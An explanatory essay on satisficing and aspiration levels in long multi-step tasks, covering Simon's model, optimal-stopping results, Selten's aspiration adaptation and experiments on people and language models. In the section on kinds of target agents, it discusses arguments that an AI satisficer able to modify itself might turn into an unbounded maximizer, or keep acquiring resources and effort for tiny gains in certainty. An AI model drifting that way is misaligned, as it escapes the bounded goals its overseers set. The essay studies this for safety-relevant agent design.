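# Satisficing over long multi-step tasks: aspiration levels, stopping, and drift toward maximizing

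## What does it mean to pursue a long task by aspiration levels?

An agent satisfices when it looks for an option that is good enough and takes it, rather than looking for the best one. The agent can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Its aspiration level is the boundary between outcomes it considers satisfactory and those it doesn't. For example, someone who wants a two-bedroom flat for under $1,500 a month satisfices by renting the first one they find that qualifies. The term "aspiration level" came from psychology. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) traces it to a German term coined by Tamara Dembo in 1931 and an English one coined by Kurt Lewin in 1935.

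Satisficing is usually contrasted with maximizing, which means choosing an option that no available option beats on some fixed measure. When outcomes are uncertain, economists generally use expected utility as the measure. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss that pays 10 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility would choose a guaranteed 6 units over the toss.

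A maximizer aims for the single best option, while a satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) points out that a satisficer behaves differently once it is inside that range, and cites foraging animals as an example. They tend to prefer variable food sources when their expected intake falls short of what they need, and reliable ones when it is enough.

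### Satisfactory or not

The formal idea goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), although Simon did not introduce the word "satisficing" until a year later. To maximize, he noted, an agent must know the possible outcomes of every option, attach a payoff to each, and rank all the payoffs on one scale. An agent that maximizes expected value also needs the probability of each outcome. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

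Simon's main simplification was to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his example, a person selling a house accepts any price above $15,000. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes the idea in the proof checker Lean as a function that equals 1 when the outcome exceeds a reference point and 0 otherwise.

Simon himself raised the objection that the seller would surely rather have $25,000 than $16,000, and he had more than one reply. Offers may arrive one at a time, so that the seller must answer each before seeing the next and cannot choose between $16,000 and $25,000. Or the two-valued payoff may be a fair approximation to a finer scale on which extra money matters less and less. The second reply works only to the extent that the extra $9,000 matters little to the seller. The first seems stronger, but it raises the question of where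 a sensible seller would set the price, which Simon took up in an appendix.

A satisficing agent first identifies a set of satisfactory outcomes, then searches for an option whose possible outcomes all fall in that set. If options come up one after another, it takes the first that passes, so the order of search can determine the choice. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also mates, and Simon conceded that no theory predicted which mate the player would find first. If the aspiration level stays fixed, the option taken is also the best one seen so far, since every earlier option failed. According to Artinger and colleagues, Simon later thought "best so far" a better summary of his idea than "good enough".

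Simon roughly estimated how much work this saves in two middle-game chess positions. A sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for lines that led to a clearly won position, and ignoring how good the other lines might be, he had to examine fewer than 100 in each case. The saving depends on enough of the won positions being recognizable as won, and would be much smaller for a player who could not tell them from level ones.

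He drew the same contrast from the mathematics of planning. A wartime mobilization plan is feasible if it needs no more workers or steel than the country has. The optimal plan is the feasible one with the highest payoff, and finding it takes further computation. If the planner asks only that the payoff exceed a given amount, that requirement becomes one more inequality alongside the limits on labor and steel, and any plan that satisfies them all will do. The approach also works for goals that have no common unit. Someone comparing jobs can set minimum levels for salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets all three without deciding how much salary to trade for better weather.

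There may be no option that meets the aspiration level, or there may be several. Simon wrote that satisficing is a reasonable substitute for optimizing provided the minimum can be set "reasonably". Shinriki and colleagues describe a limiting case in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. If the aspiration level is halfway between the average rewards of the best option and the runner-up, only the best option passes, so the satisficer has the same target as a maximizer. If the level is below every option, the agent can stop at whatever it tries first. We therefore learn little from knowing that an agent satisfices unless we also know its aspiration level.

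### What a long task adds

The house seller makes only one sale, but in a long task, present choices alter later options. A builder who accepts the first adequate foundation also determines how many storeys the house can carry, and would overlook this if the aspiration level covered only the foundation.

One response is to have the agent judge whole plans instead of single steps and choose a strategy for the entire sequence at the outset. Simon thought this would quickly exceed the agent's capacity to compute. Three options at each of twenty steps, for example, give about 3.5 billion possible sequences, even before accounting for chance.

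His compromise was to score each step by two payoffs. One is the immediate payoff, what the step yields now. The other is the position in which the step leaves the agent for later. For a household these would be consumption and savings. Simon also imagined a chess game that pays the players every ten moves according to the pieces they have left. A player who looked only at the payment might snatch a piece on the tenth move and begin the eleventh in a lost position. Simon's player picks a planning horizon and counts the quality of the position at that horizon as part of the payoff. (Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, tie the position payoff to the history of the decision, where Simon stressed what it makes possible next. A position is presumably both.)

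Combined with the rule for jobs, this gives a workable account of how to satisfice through a long task, though Simon did not explicitly combine the two. A step is good enough if its immediate payoff reaches one aspiration level and the position it leaves the agent in reaches another. The agent takes the first step that meets both levels, then looks for the next step in the same way.

The weak point is estimating the value of a position. Simon acknowledged that to compute it exactly, the agent would have to extend its strategy past the horizon, which is the computation he wanted to spare it. He noted that errors in these estimates matter less if the agent discounts later payoffs. That helps when payoffs arrive throughout the task, but much less with a bridge or a doctoral thesis, where nearly all of the payoff comes at the end and almost all the value before then is in the position.

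### One target, several kinds of agent

Later writers have used the name "satisficer", or the language of targets, for agents that behave quite differently when outcomes are uncertain. To see how they differ, suppose the target is 9 units, each unit is worth one unit of utility, and reaching 9 exactly counts as success. The agent has three options: a sure 9, a 10% chance of 100 (and otherwise nothing), and a sure 100.

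| Agent | What it checks or scores | Sure 9 | 10% chance of 100 | Sure 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected-utility satisficer | Is the expected total at least 9? | yes (9) | yes (10) | yes (100) |
| Capped maximizer | Expected total, counting nothing above 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Target-probability maximizer | Chance of reaching 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Agent with a two-sided target | Is the expected total between 8 and 11? | yes | yes | no |
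| Agent that needs every outcome to be satisfactory | Is each possible outcome at least 9? | yes | no | yes |

The expected-utility satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) describes such an agent, which has a target of 9 paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. In the example, the expected-utility satisficer accepts all three options, including a gamble that leaves it with nothing nine times out of ten. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a more extreme case. A 10^-100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips has an expected total of 10, so the agent would accept it, even though it would turn down a sure 7. Since all three options in the table are equally acceptable to the agent, something outside the rule has to determine which one it takes.

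The same commenter proposed what amounts to a capped maximizer, an agent that maximizes a utility that stops rising at a set level. The expected-utility satisficer averages the outcomes and then compares the average with 9. The capped maximizer treats any outcome above 9 as 9 before averaging, so the 100 in the gamble counts as 9 and the gamble scores 0.9. It is indifferent between a sure 9 and a sure 100.

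A target-probability maximizer picks the option most likely to reach the target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, distinguish this from satisficing, which they define as taking the first action that meets the target. They also prove that if the target may be uncertain, choosing the action most likely to meet it is formally the same as maximizing expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the probability that it meets the target. Using targets is therefore not enough to avoid maximizing. An observer could not tell from an agent's choices whether it was maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting a target.

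The capped maximizer and the target-probability maximizer rank the options in the table identically, but they disagree if a sure 7 is added. The capped maximizer scores it 7 and much prefers it to the gamble, whereas the target-probability maximizer scores it 0 and takes the gamble. This difference could matter a great deal over a long task, because an agent that has fallen behind will settle for a near miss if it is a capped maximizer but take long shots if it is a target-probability maximizer.

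Both seem satisfied in the example only because it includes options with certain outcomes. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, describes an AI system whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The system ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999, so if more effort always makes success slightly more likely, it has a reason to keep working even after it paints a car. The same is true of the capped maximizer, which Armstrong pictured obsessively counting the paperclips it already had.

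With a two-sided target, exceeding the upper limit is also a failure. Another of Armstrong's commenters suggested the band from 8 to 11. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) develops this kind of goal into a full design, in which the user gives the agent a set of acceptable expected totals. In this design, a plain satisficer is the special case where the upper limit equals the highest expected total the agent could achieve. In the example, only the two-sided target rules out the sure 100. It still allows the gamble, which can end only in 0 or 100, because the limits apply to the average. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the variance of the total small, which would count against such a gamble.

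The last row of the table is Simon's own procedure. An agent that follows it refuses the gamble because one possible outcome is unsatisfactory, and it would refuse even if the chance of 100 were 99%. This rule is so demanding that in a long task, where something can always go wrong, an agent that took it literally might find no acceptable option and would have to widen its search or lower its aspiration level.

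*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024), by the research project SatisfIA, defines a maximizer by its procedure, which is to take an objective function and search for the action that scores highest, or nearly so. This avoids the objection that all five agents maximize something, which one could raise because, for any choice, one can later invent a function that ranks it highest. Under this definition, the capped maximizer and the target-probability maximizer are maximizers with modest-looking goals, and the other three agents need not be maximizers. Armstrong, arguing with a commenter over which version deserved the name, concluded that the dispute was purely linguistic. That may be so, but the agents make different choices, so an argument about one may not hold for another.

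This affects stability, meaning whether an agent that starts a long task with a bounded target still has one many steps later. An agent drifts toward maximizing if it comes to behave as if more were always better. A capped or target-probability maximizer maximizes from the start, so the issue is how far it will go for a last small gain in certainty. An expected-utility satisficer does not start as a maximizer, but it could become one in at least three ways. Its aspiration level may rise, as tends to happen after a run of easy successes. If it can modify itself, it may find, as Armstrong argued, that becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach its target. It may also face pressure from competitors that keep gathering resources after it has stopped.

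## When should a search through successive options stop?

In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon worked out which price the house seller should accept when offers come one at a time. The seller sets an acceptance price each day, takes the day's highest offer if it is above that price, and otherwise keeps the house and sets a new price the next day. The seller aims to maximize the expected sale price.

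Simon used calculus to find the best acceptance price, but it can also be found by comparing today's offer with the continuation value. This is the average price a seller can expect after refusing today's offer, assuming sensible decisions from then on. The seller should accept any offer above the continuation value and refuse any below it, so that value is the best acceptance price. Each day's continuation value depends on the next day's, so Simon assumed a last day on which the house would certainly sell and worked backward from it.

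Suppose one offer arrives each day, every price between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the seller must take the last offer. With one offer left, the seller expects 0.5. With two left, the seller should accept the next offer if it is above 0.5. Half of offers are, and those average 0.75. Otherwise the seller moves on to the last offer and expects 0.5, so the expected price with two offers left is 0.625. If the seller expects v from continuing, having one more offer to consider first raises the expected price to (1 + v^2)/2. This gives 0.695 with three offers left and 0.742 with four. A seller who expects four offers should therefore accept the first only if it is above 0.695, the second if it is above 0.625, the third if it is above 0.5, and the fourth at any price.

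Mathematicians call this Moser's problem. Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, studies the reversed version, in which lower numbers are better, and compares the best stopping rule with a prophet who sees every draw in advance. When the number of offers, n, is large, the seller's expected price is about 1 − 2/n and the prophet's is about 1 − 1/n, or roughly 0.98 and 0.99 for 100 offers. On average, the best rule stops about a third of the way through.

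The seller's acceptance price is an aspiration level that falls as the deadline approaches. A fixed price can do nearly as well. If the seller holds out for 0.6 on the first three offers, there is a 78.4% chance that one of them will qualify, and qualifying offers average 0.8. Otherwise the seller takes the fourth, which averages 0.5. The expected price is about 0.735, or about 99% of the best possible. Any fixed price between 0.5 and 0.7 gets at least 96%. A seller who insists on 0.9 does much worse, at about 0.62, because nearly three times in four none of the first three offers is high enough. So Simon's condition that the seller set the minimum "reasonably" allows a wide range of prices in this example, though not one as high as 0.9.

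### Cheap search raises the standard

*Applications. Markov Models*, a chapter of Thomas Ferguson's lecture notes on optimal stopping, solves a version with no deadline in which the seller pays for each offer, as with an advertisement or a week's mortgage payment. A seller who refuses an offer is back where they started, apart from the money already spent, so there is no reason to change the acceptance price. The best acceptance price, r, is the one at which the expected gain from one more offer equals its cost.

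With offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next offer beats r with probability 1 − r, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − r)/2 on average. So r solves

cost = (1 − r)^2 / 2.

If each offer costs 0.02, r is 0.8. The seller looks at five offers on average, spends 0.1 on them and sells for an average of 0.9, which leaves 0.8. If each offer costs 0.0002, r is 0.98 and the seller looks at fifty offers on average.

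This is satisficing with a fixed aspiration level. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Search and Satisficing*, derive the same rule for someone buying a car from a large lot, who spends time and effort inspecting each car and can return to any car already seen. The argument again works backward from the last option. With one car left to inspect, looking is worthwhile only if the best car so far is below some level. With two left, a buyer whose best car is below that level should look. A buyer whose best car is above it would stop after one more inspection anyway, and that inspection isn't worth the time and effort. The same reasoning applies however many cars are left, so the level does not depend on the size of the lot. It falls as inspection takes more time and effort, and rises if the cars vary more in quality. Dean notes that the buyer must already know how quality is distributed and learn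 nothing new about it during the search.

Cutting the cost of an offer by a factor of 100 moved the acceptance price from 0.8 to 0.98. As the cost of search falls, a well-set "good enough" level approaches the highest possible offer. If offers have no upper limit, the level keeps rising. For example, if offers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same cut in cost raises the acceptance price from about 3.9 to about 8.5. A searcher who recomputes the level whenever the cost falls will become more and more demanding without any change in values. To an observer, this would look a lot like drift toward maximizing.

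The result that satisficers become more demanding as search gets easier applies only to aspiration levels they derived from the difficulty of searching. A tenant who needs two bedrooms for under $1,500 has no reason to want a third just because a website has made searching easier.

### Options of different kinds

So far each option has been like the last, but in a long task the options usually differ, so the agent has to decide which to investigate as well as when to stop. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined Pandora facing a row of closed boxes. Each box contains a prize of unknown value and has its own odds, opening fee and possibly delay. She may open as many as she likes but can keep only the best prize.

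Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, which is the sure prize that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If there are no delays, this is the price at which the fee equals the expected excess of the box's prize over that price, as in the seller's problem. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best prize in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. She can work out each reservation price from that box alone, without planning the rest of the search.

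The best option to try first can be the one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves the firm 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The firm should still develop omega first, because its reservation price is about 58.0, against 55.8 for alpha. Starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

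This is because a box is worth opening early for its chance of ending the search. If omega fails, the firm can still turn to alpha, so how badly omega fails doesn't affect the order. When several approaches would solve the same problem equally well, the rule simplifies to trying the one with the highest chance of success per dollar first. Because Pandora opens the most promising boxes first, the prize she needs to stop gets smaller as she goes on.

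Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on his assumptions. Opening one box must reveal nothing about the others, and Pandora cannot abandon a box halfway, open several at once, face a binding deadline, or take a box without opening it. *Pandoras box* drops the last restriction and shows that ranking the boxes by separate scores is then no longer optimal in general. Real projects often break several of these assumptions at once. For example, people usually learn something from a failed attempt that applies to the next one.

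### Is satisficing only maximizing with search costs?

Simon argued that the seller rarely knows enough to calculate the best acceptance price, so satisficing is not just maximizing with the cost of search included. Once the price is set, the seller need only compare it with the current offer. To set the best price, however, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers in every later period. Simon also thought that people generally do not know what further search will cost them.

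He described what a seller without this information might do instead. The seller picks a price at which the house would certainly sell by some date, starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers come in, and adjusts the price up or down until an acceptable one arrives. There are no probability calculations at any point. (How levels should move with experience over many decisions is a larger question.)

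This seems right about how the seller decides, but it is less informative about what the seller wants. Simon's improvising seller would still prefer more money, and with better information would presumably move to the optimal price. Satisficing here is a method for an agent that prefers more to less, and someone with no use for a higher price is a different case.

A maximizer might answer that the seller should gather information about offers until more is not worth gathering. But then the seller has to decide how long to gather it, and how long to spend deciding that. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, calls this the regress problem and illustrates it with saving for retirement. You can choose an amount to save, or a way of choosing the amount, or a way of choosing among ways of choosing. Each step describes your situation more fully but looks less like a problem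 anyone actually faces.

The philosopher Jon Elster proposed stopping the regress by satisficing, so that at some level you stop deliberating and act. Thorstad agrees that people should often act without more deliberation, but can't see how satisficing justifies doing so. A satisficer needs an aspiration level, an order of search and a way of adjusting the level, and can deliberate about all three.

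Thorstad's own answer is to assess each level separately. An act is rational if no available act has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way of deciding has higher expected utility once we count the time and effort of thinking. The two verdicts can differ. In Thorstad's example, a traveler who wants a hotel within five miles of a conference for under $150 passes over an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely adequate one near the top of the price range. Satisficing may have been the best way to decide, even though a better room was available. Since each level has its own answer, nobody has to solve the infinite series of levels, and people may face only the first few because they cannot deliberate at the higher ones.

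This is a convincing account of how to judge decisions. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to stop thinking, because comparing ways of deciding by their expected utility requires much of the information that Simon's seller lacked. Thorstad suggests that people often make this choice by paying attention to feelings that arise as they deliberate, without forming explicit beliefs about their own reasoning.

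### How people search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested the fixed-level rule on students at New York University. The students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions, so searching a list took effort. In a first experiment, 22 students failed to choose the highest amount 38% of the time overall, and 65% of the time on lists of 40 amounts with seven operations each.

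To see where people stopped, the researchers ran a second experiment with 76 students, who could change their selection at any time. The computer paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so it was in their interest to select the best amount they had found so far. Most students moved from lower amounts to higher ones. A fixed threshold for each kind of list fitted about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for arbitrary decisions. A time limit explained the behavior poorly, since students who found a high amount at once tended to stop early.

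The thresholds moved partly as the theory predicts. On lists of 40, the estimates were $15.54 for simple sums and $10.84 for complicated ones, which take more effort to check. But on lists of 10 they were only $9.54 and $6.36, although in theory the length of the list should make no difference. Perhaps people expect more from a longer list. The payment scheme also made further search less likely to pay off as the two minutes ran down, so the best threshold fell over time. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' thresholds fell too, and suggested that the students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings. However, the estimates pool all the students, which could hide differences between individuals.

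People relax their standards when the deadline is obvious and they cannot return to earlier options. In *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* (Baumann, Singmann and colleagues, 2020), 129 people shopped for airline tickets in 200 rounds each. Every round offered up to ten prices, one at a time, averaging $180 with a standard deviation of $20. The highest price a shopper should accept rises along a curve as the tickets run out, but the participants' limits rose in a nearly straight line. A model with a starting limit, a constant slope and some randomness described their choices almost as well as one with a separate limit for every position.

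The straight line made people too easy to please at the start and too choosy near the end. They accepted the ninth ticket 28% of the time, compared with 50% under the best rule. On average they stopped at ticket 4.7, compared with 5.2 under the best rule, and earned 6% less. They did not improve over the 200 rounds. In a second experiment, participants searched longer when good tickets were scarce and less when they were plentiful, the reverse of the best policy. The linear pattern also held in a third experiment, with prices modeled on those of 60 real products.

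Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked participants' eyes as they chose under time pressure, and concluded that the rule participants used to stop searching also combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

### Repeated attempts by language models

A language model working on a long programming or research task can submit a solution, see its score, and try to improve it. Either the model or the software that runs it must decide when to stop. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on parts of this problem. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) made a model reason for longer by suppressing the marker that ends its reasoning, and other researchers built monitors that abandon failing attempts early. Zheng and colleagues ask whether the decision to stop should depend on how long the model has gone without improving or on how far its score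 is below what seems achievable.

They call the second quantity headroom and measure it against a reference score for the task. They assume that each further step has a cost, that the chance of an improvement falls as time passes and as a dry spell lengthens, and that the expected size of an improvement grows with headroom. Under these assumptions, they prove that the model should continue if headroom is above an upper threshold and stop if it is below a lower one. Between the two thresholds, the proof doesn't settle the decision, and a dry spell may affect it. If dry spells have no effect on the chance of improvement, the thresholds coincide and the best rule is to stop once the score is close enough to the reference. The score at which the model stops is then an aspiration level, which stays the same or falls as the task goes on.

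Zheng and colleagues analyzed 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks, and 1,517 runs by nine models on FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks. Most of the FrontierSWE analysis uses the 724 runs with complete scores. They compared runs of the same model on the same task at the same point in time. When one run was 10 points behind another, its next improvement was larger by 6.5 points on AutoLab and 8.7 on FrontierSWE. Each doubling of a stretch without improvement lowered the odds of an improvement in the next step by 8% on AutoLab and 26% on FrontierSWE, but had no detectable effect on the size of the improvement.

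The models did not seem to stop because their scores had reached an aspiration level. On AutoLab, the model ended 66% of runs itself, typically after about a third of the time allowed. Models tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not the submission had improved the score, and the current score did not predict stopping. Similar runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline.

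Zheng and colleagues then replayed the recorded runs under different stopping rules. Restarting whenever a model quit, and keeping the best result, added 4.4 and 3.5 points within the same time allowance. Another rule estimated the expected gain from the remaining room for improvement and the elapsed time, then weighed it against the extra time required. It beat tuned alternatives by 5.9 and 5.4 points and used half the allowance on average. The same rule based on periods without improvement gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points. The replays assume that a model would behave the same way under a shorter announced limit. The reference scores also came from other models' attempts at the same task, which may not exist for a new one.

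The replays also tested a fixed aspiration level, stopping each run when it reached the reference score. This rule gained 2.4 points on AutoLab and lost 0.6 on FrontierSWE, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The house seller who pays for each offer can keep one level because they are in the same position after every refusal. But a model's prospects change with its score and the time it has used, so a level that was sensible at the start may be too high or too low a few hours later.

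## How do aspiration levels move over a long run of decisions?

Simon expected an agent that faces a series of similar choices to raise its aspiration level when it finds satisfactory options easily and lower it when it struggles to find them. He called this a "vague principle", but it would fix two weaknesses of satisficing. An agent with no satisfactory option would lower its level until it found one, and an agent with many would raise its level until few remained, so its choice would depend less on the order of search.

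The agent can also change the range of options it considers. A tenant who can't find a two-bedroom flat for under $1,500 may raise the limit to $1,600 or look in the next neighborhood. Simon thought that more persistent agents rely more on widening their search and less on lowering their standards. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, at odds they could not calculate. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he allowed and widened the search by trying to invent safer ones. One could calculate how persistent an agent should be if it knew how much effort finding new options would take, but Simon thought agents generally don't know this.

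### A level that follows results

The simplest way to make the principle precise is

new level = old level + fraction × (latest result − old level).

If a salesperson starts with a target of 50 sales a month and moves it a fifth of the way toward each month's result, three months of 60 sales raise the target to 52, 53.6 and then 54.9. A month of 40 sales then lowers it to 51.9. If every month brought 60 sales, the target would rise toward 60 and level off. The target is a weighted average of the starting level and past results, in which recent results count more than older ones.

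Simon thought that aspiration levels probably do not rise and fall equally easily. Suppose sales alternate between 60 in good months and 40 in bad ones, and the salesperson moves the target a fifth of the way toward that month's sales after a good month but only a tenth of the way after a bad one. The target then hovers around 53.5 while sales average 50, so the salesperson will go on being slightly disappointed on average.

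Unlike in these examples, the results depend on the target when the agent searches until it finds something good enough, and the formula can then keep raising the level indefinitely. Suppose a dealer sells one house after another, with offers spread evenly between 0 and 1 as in Simon's problem. The dealer accepts the first offer above the current level, so every sale price is above the level and raises it. If the level starts at 0.5 and again closes a fifth of the gap after each sale, it averages 0.55 after one sale, 0.83 after ten and 0.94 after twenty. The dealer needs two offers per sale at first and about sixteen by the end.

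This happens because the dealer counts the sale price as the result and ignores the cost of waiting. Suppose each offer costs 0.02 and the dealer subtracts that cost before comparing the result with the level. At a level of 0.5, the average sale brings 0.75 and costs 0.04, which leaves 0.71, so the level still rises. At 0.9, the average sale brings 0.95 but costs 0.2, which leaves 0.75, so the level falls. The level settles around 0.8, which is the best acceptance price for this cost according to Ferguson's formula. The dealer gets close to that price without knowing anything about the distribution of offers, though luck will keep moving the level up and down a little.

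The same formula can therefore produce endless escalation or a nearly optimal standard, depending on whether the agent counts the resources spent on its successes. An agent that records the quality of its finished work but not the hours spent can keep raising its standard, like the first dealer.

A level may also move to help an agent tell options apart, which has little to do with ambition. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) considers an agent that must pick the better of two options but can tell only which of a few thresholds each one passes. With a single threshold, this is Simon's division into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. If both options pass or both fail, the agent has to guess and is wrong half the time. It therefore picks the worse option 25% of the time if half of all options pass, and 41% of the time if only a tenth pass.

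A simple rule puts the threshold in the right place by raising it a notch after any outcome above it and lowering it a notch after any outcome below it. Robson and colleagues prove that, as the notches become very small, the threshold settles at the median outcome. With several thresholds, a similar rule spaces them so that outcomes are equally likely to fall in each interval. If all the rewards improve, the threshold rises until half of them fall below it again, and the agent ends up no more satisfied than before, an effect known as the "hedonic treadmill". The agent's preferences have not changed, though an observer might see an agent that is never content for long. It was trying to pick the better option all along, and the moving threshold helps it tell which one that is.

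### Several goals that are never added up

Long projects usually have more than one goal. The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how aspirations for several goals move together, which he and Sauermann first published in German in 1962. *Aspiration Adaptation Theory* (Selten, 1996) later set it out more formally in English. The agent in this theory never converts its goals into a single score.

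Each goal has a scale with a limited number of steps, so the possible combinations of targets form a grid. The agent has an urgency order, which determines the goal it would most like to raise next, and a retreat variable, which is the goal it lowers when it has asked for too much. It does not know in advance which combinations are feasible, but it can find out about any particular one. As Selten (2011), in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, explains, planning then follows three rules:

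1. If the current combination is feasible and at least one goal can go up a step, raise the most urgent goal that can.
2. If the combination is not feasible, lower the retreat variable by one step.
3. If the combination is feasible but no goal can go up, carry out the plan and begin the next period from the same combination.

Suppose a firm has targets for profit, in steps of $100,000, and for new customers, in steps of 100. The table shows what is feasible in a normal year and in a bad one.

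| Profit target | Most new customers in a normal year | Most new customers in a bad year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | 600 | 400 |
| $200,000 | 500 | 300 |
| $300,000 | 400 | 100 |
| $400,000 | 200 | 0 |
| $500,000 | not feasible | not feasible |

The firm starts a normal year aiming for $200,000 in profit and 200 customers, with profit the more urgent goal. It raises the profit target to $300,000 and then to $400,000. It can't reach $500,000, and it can't reach 300 customers while keeping the profit target at $400,000, so it stops at $400,000 and 200 customers. If new customers had been more urgent, it would have stopped at $200,000 and 500 customers.

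Then the firm has a bad year and can no longer reach $400,000 in profit and 200 customers. If profit is the retreat variable, the firm tries $300,000, which is still too high, and then $200,000, which works. It can't raise profit again from there, but it can raise the customer target to 300. When normal conditions return, the firm moves up to $300,000 and 400 customers and stops. The market and the firm's priorities are the same as in the first year, but the bad year has changed where the firm ends up. A maximizer with a fixed way of trading profit against customers would have gone back to its original choice, unless it valued the two outcomes equally.

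Selten's agent keeps raising its targets until it can't raise any of them further, whereas Simon's stops at the first feasible combination. With only one goal, the three rules would take Selten's agent to the highest feasible step, which is effectively maximizing. With several goals, it also reaches a limit, but it doesn't compare the combination it reaches with others at the limit because it has no common scale for comparing them. A manager who combined profit and customers into one performance index would remove this obstacle to maximizing.

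The rules don't limit how far the agent can lower its aspirations. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) adds a floor for each goal in a small AI model that reviews actions proposed by other software. The model estimates how each proposal would do on goals such as system integrity and speed of recovery. If a proposal meets all the current aspirations and leaves room for improvement, the model raises the aspiration level for the most urgent goal by a step. If there is no room, it keeps the levels where they are, and if no proposal meets them, it lowers the level for the retreat variable. If every proposal would breach a floor, the model rejects them all, for instance when the only ways offered to free up disk space are to wipe a live database or to crack the administrator's password.

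Hegelich and colleagues compared this design with a model of the same size that had the levels, floors and urgency order written into its prompt. The built-in version scored higher on 352 security tests (83% against 78%) but lower on a separate set of 200 cases (81.5% against 85.5%). So Selten's rules gave no consistent gain in accuracy, but they do let people trace each refusal to a particular floor.

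### How people adjust their goals

The theory was hard to test for a long time because people rarely state their goals and targets step by step. Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch (2012), in *Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited*, addressed this with software that let participants state them in each period. Each of the 63 participants ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods, with the task of maximizing total profit. They knew which variables influenced which and where there were delays, but not how strong the influences were. In each period they could choose one or more short-term variables to control, such as profit, product quality or brand awareness, and set a target for each. The software reported whether the targets were feasible and whether any could be raised.

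Selten reports that participants had more than one goal in 92% of cases. They mostly followed his rules, raising exactly one target when their combination of targets was feasible and could be improved, lowering exactly one when it was infeasible, and moving on to the next period when it was feasible but could not be improved. A vague theory can get a high hit rate by allowing almost any behavior, so the researchers subtracted from each prediction's hit rate the share of possible changes it covered. Selten considered the remaining predictive success high compared with other experiments.

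A participant who watched only current profit could increase it by neglecting quality and advertising, but later profit would suffer. Participants did better the more often their goals covered all three of profit, quality and brand awareness. The most successful one had such goals in every period and earned over 94% of the highest possible profit, which the researchers calculated from the market's exact equations.

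*Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation* (2008), an earlier account of the experiment by Selten and colleagues, reports that in many cases participants' targets became nearly stationary, staying about the same for several periods in a row. Participants whose targets settled in this way tended to earn more than the others and were more likely to keep the same set of goal variables. Keeping the same goal variables was itself strongly correlated with profit.

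Someone who understood the market well would have had less reason to change goals and would have earned more anyway, so the experiment does not establish that people do better if they settle on a standard and keep it. Some participants who had reached a stationary point also departed from the theory by looking for a more profitable one. Understandably, they did not treat meeting every target as a reason to stop looking, because their task was to maximize profit and the targets were only a means to it.

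A second experiment, which Selten described in his 2011 lecture, shows a different kind of drift. Participants ran a financial institution in a world with rare but severe crises. One group set goals, which could include the highest rate of loan defaults that the institution should be able to survive. The other group set only the amounts to invest and borrow. As quiet periods went by, the second group took more and more risk, although they had learned nothing new about crises. The first group's risk-taking stayed steadier. Selten's explanation was that people who had to state a target for surviving a crisis noticed that they had no new information to justify changing it. In a long task with rare disasters, a run of good results is poor evidence that a standard is too cautious, so a rule that adjusts the standard after every result would relax it without good reason.

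### When adjustment ends in maximizing

The dealer who counted the cost of waiting drifted to the optimal price in one special case. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, prove a much more general result. They study a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the same few options, each of which gives random results with a fixed average that the agent does not know.

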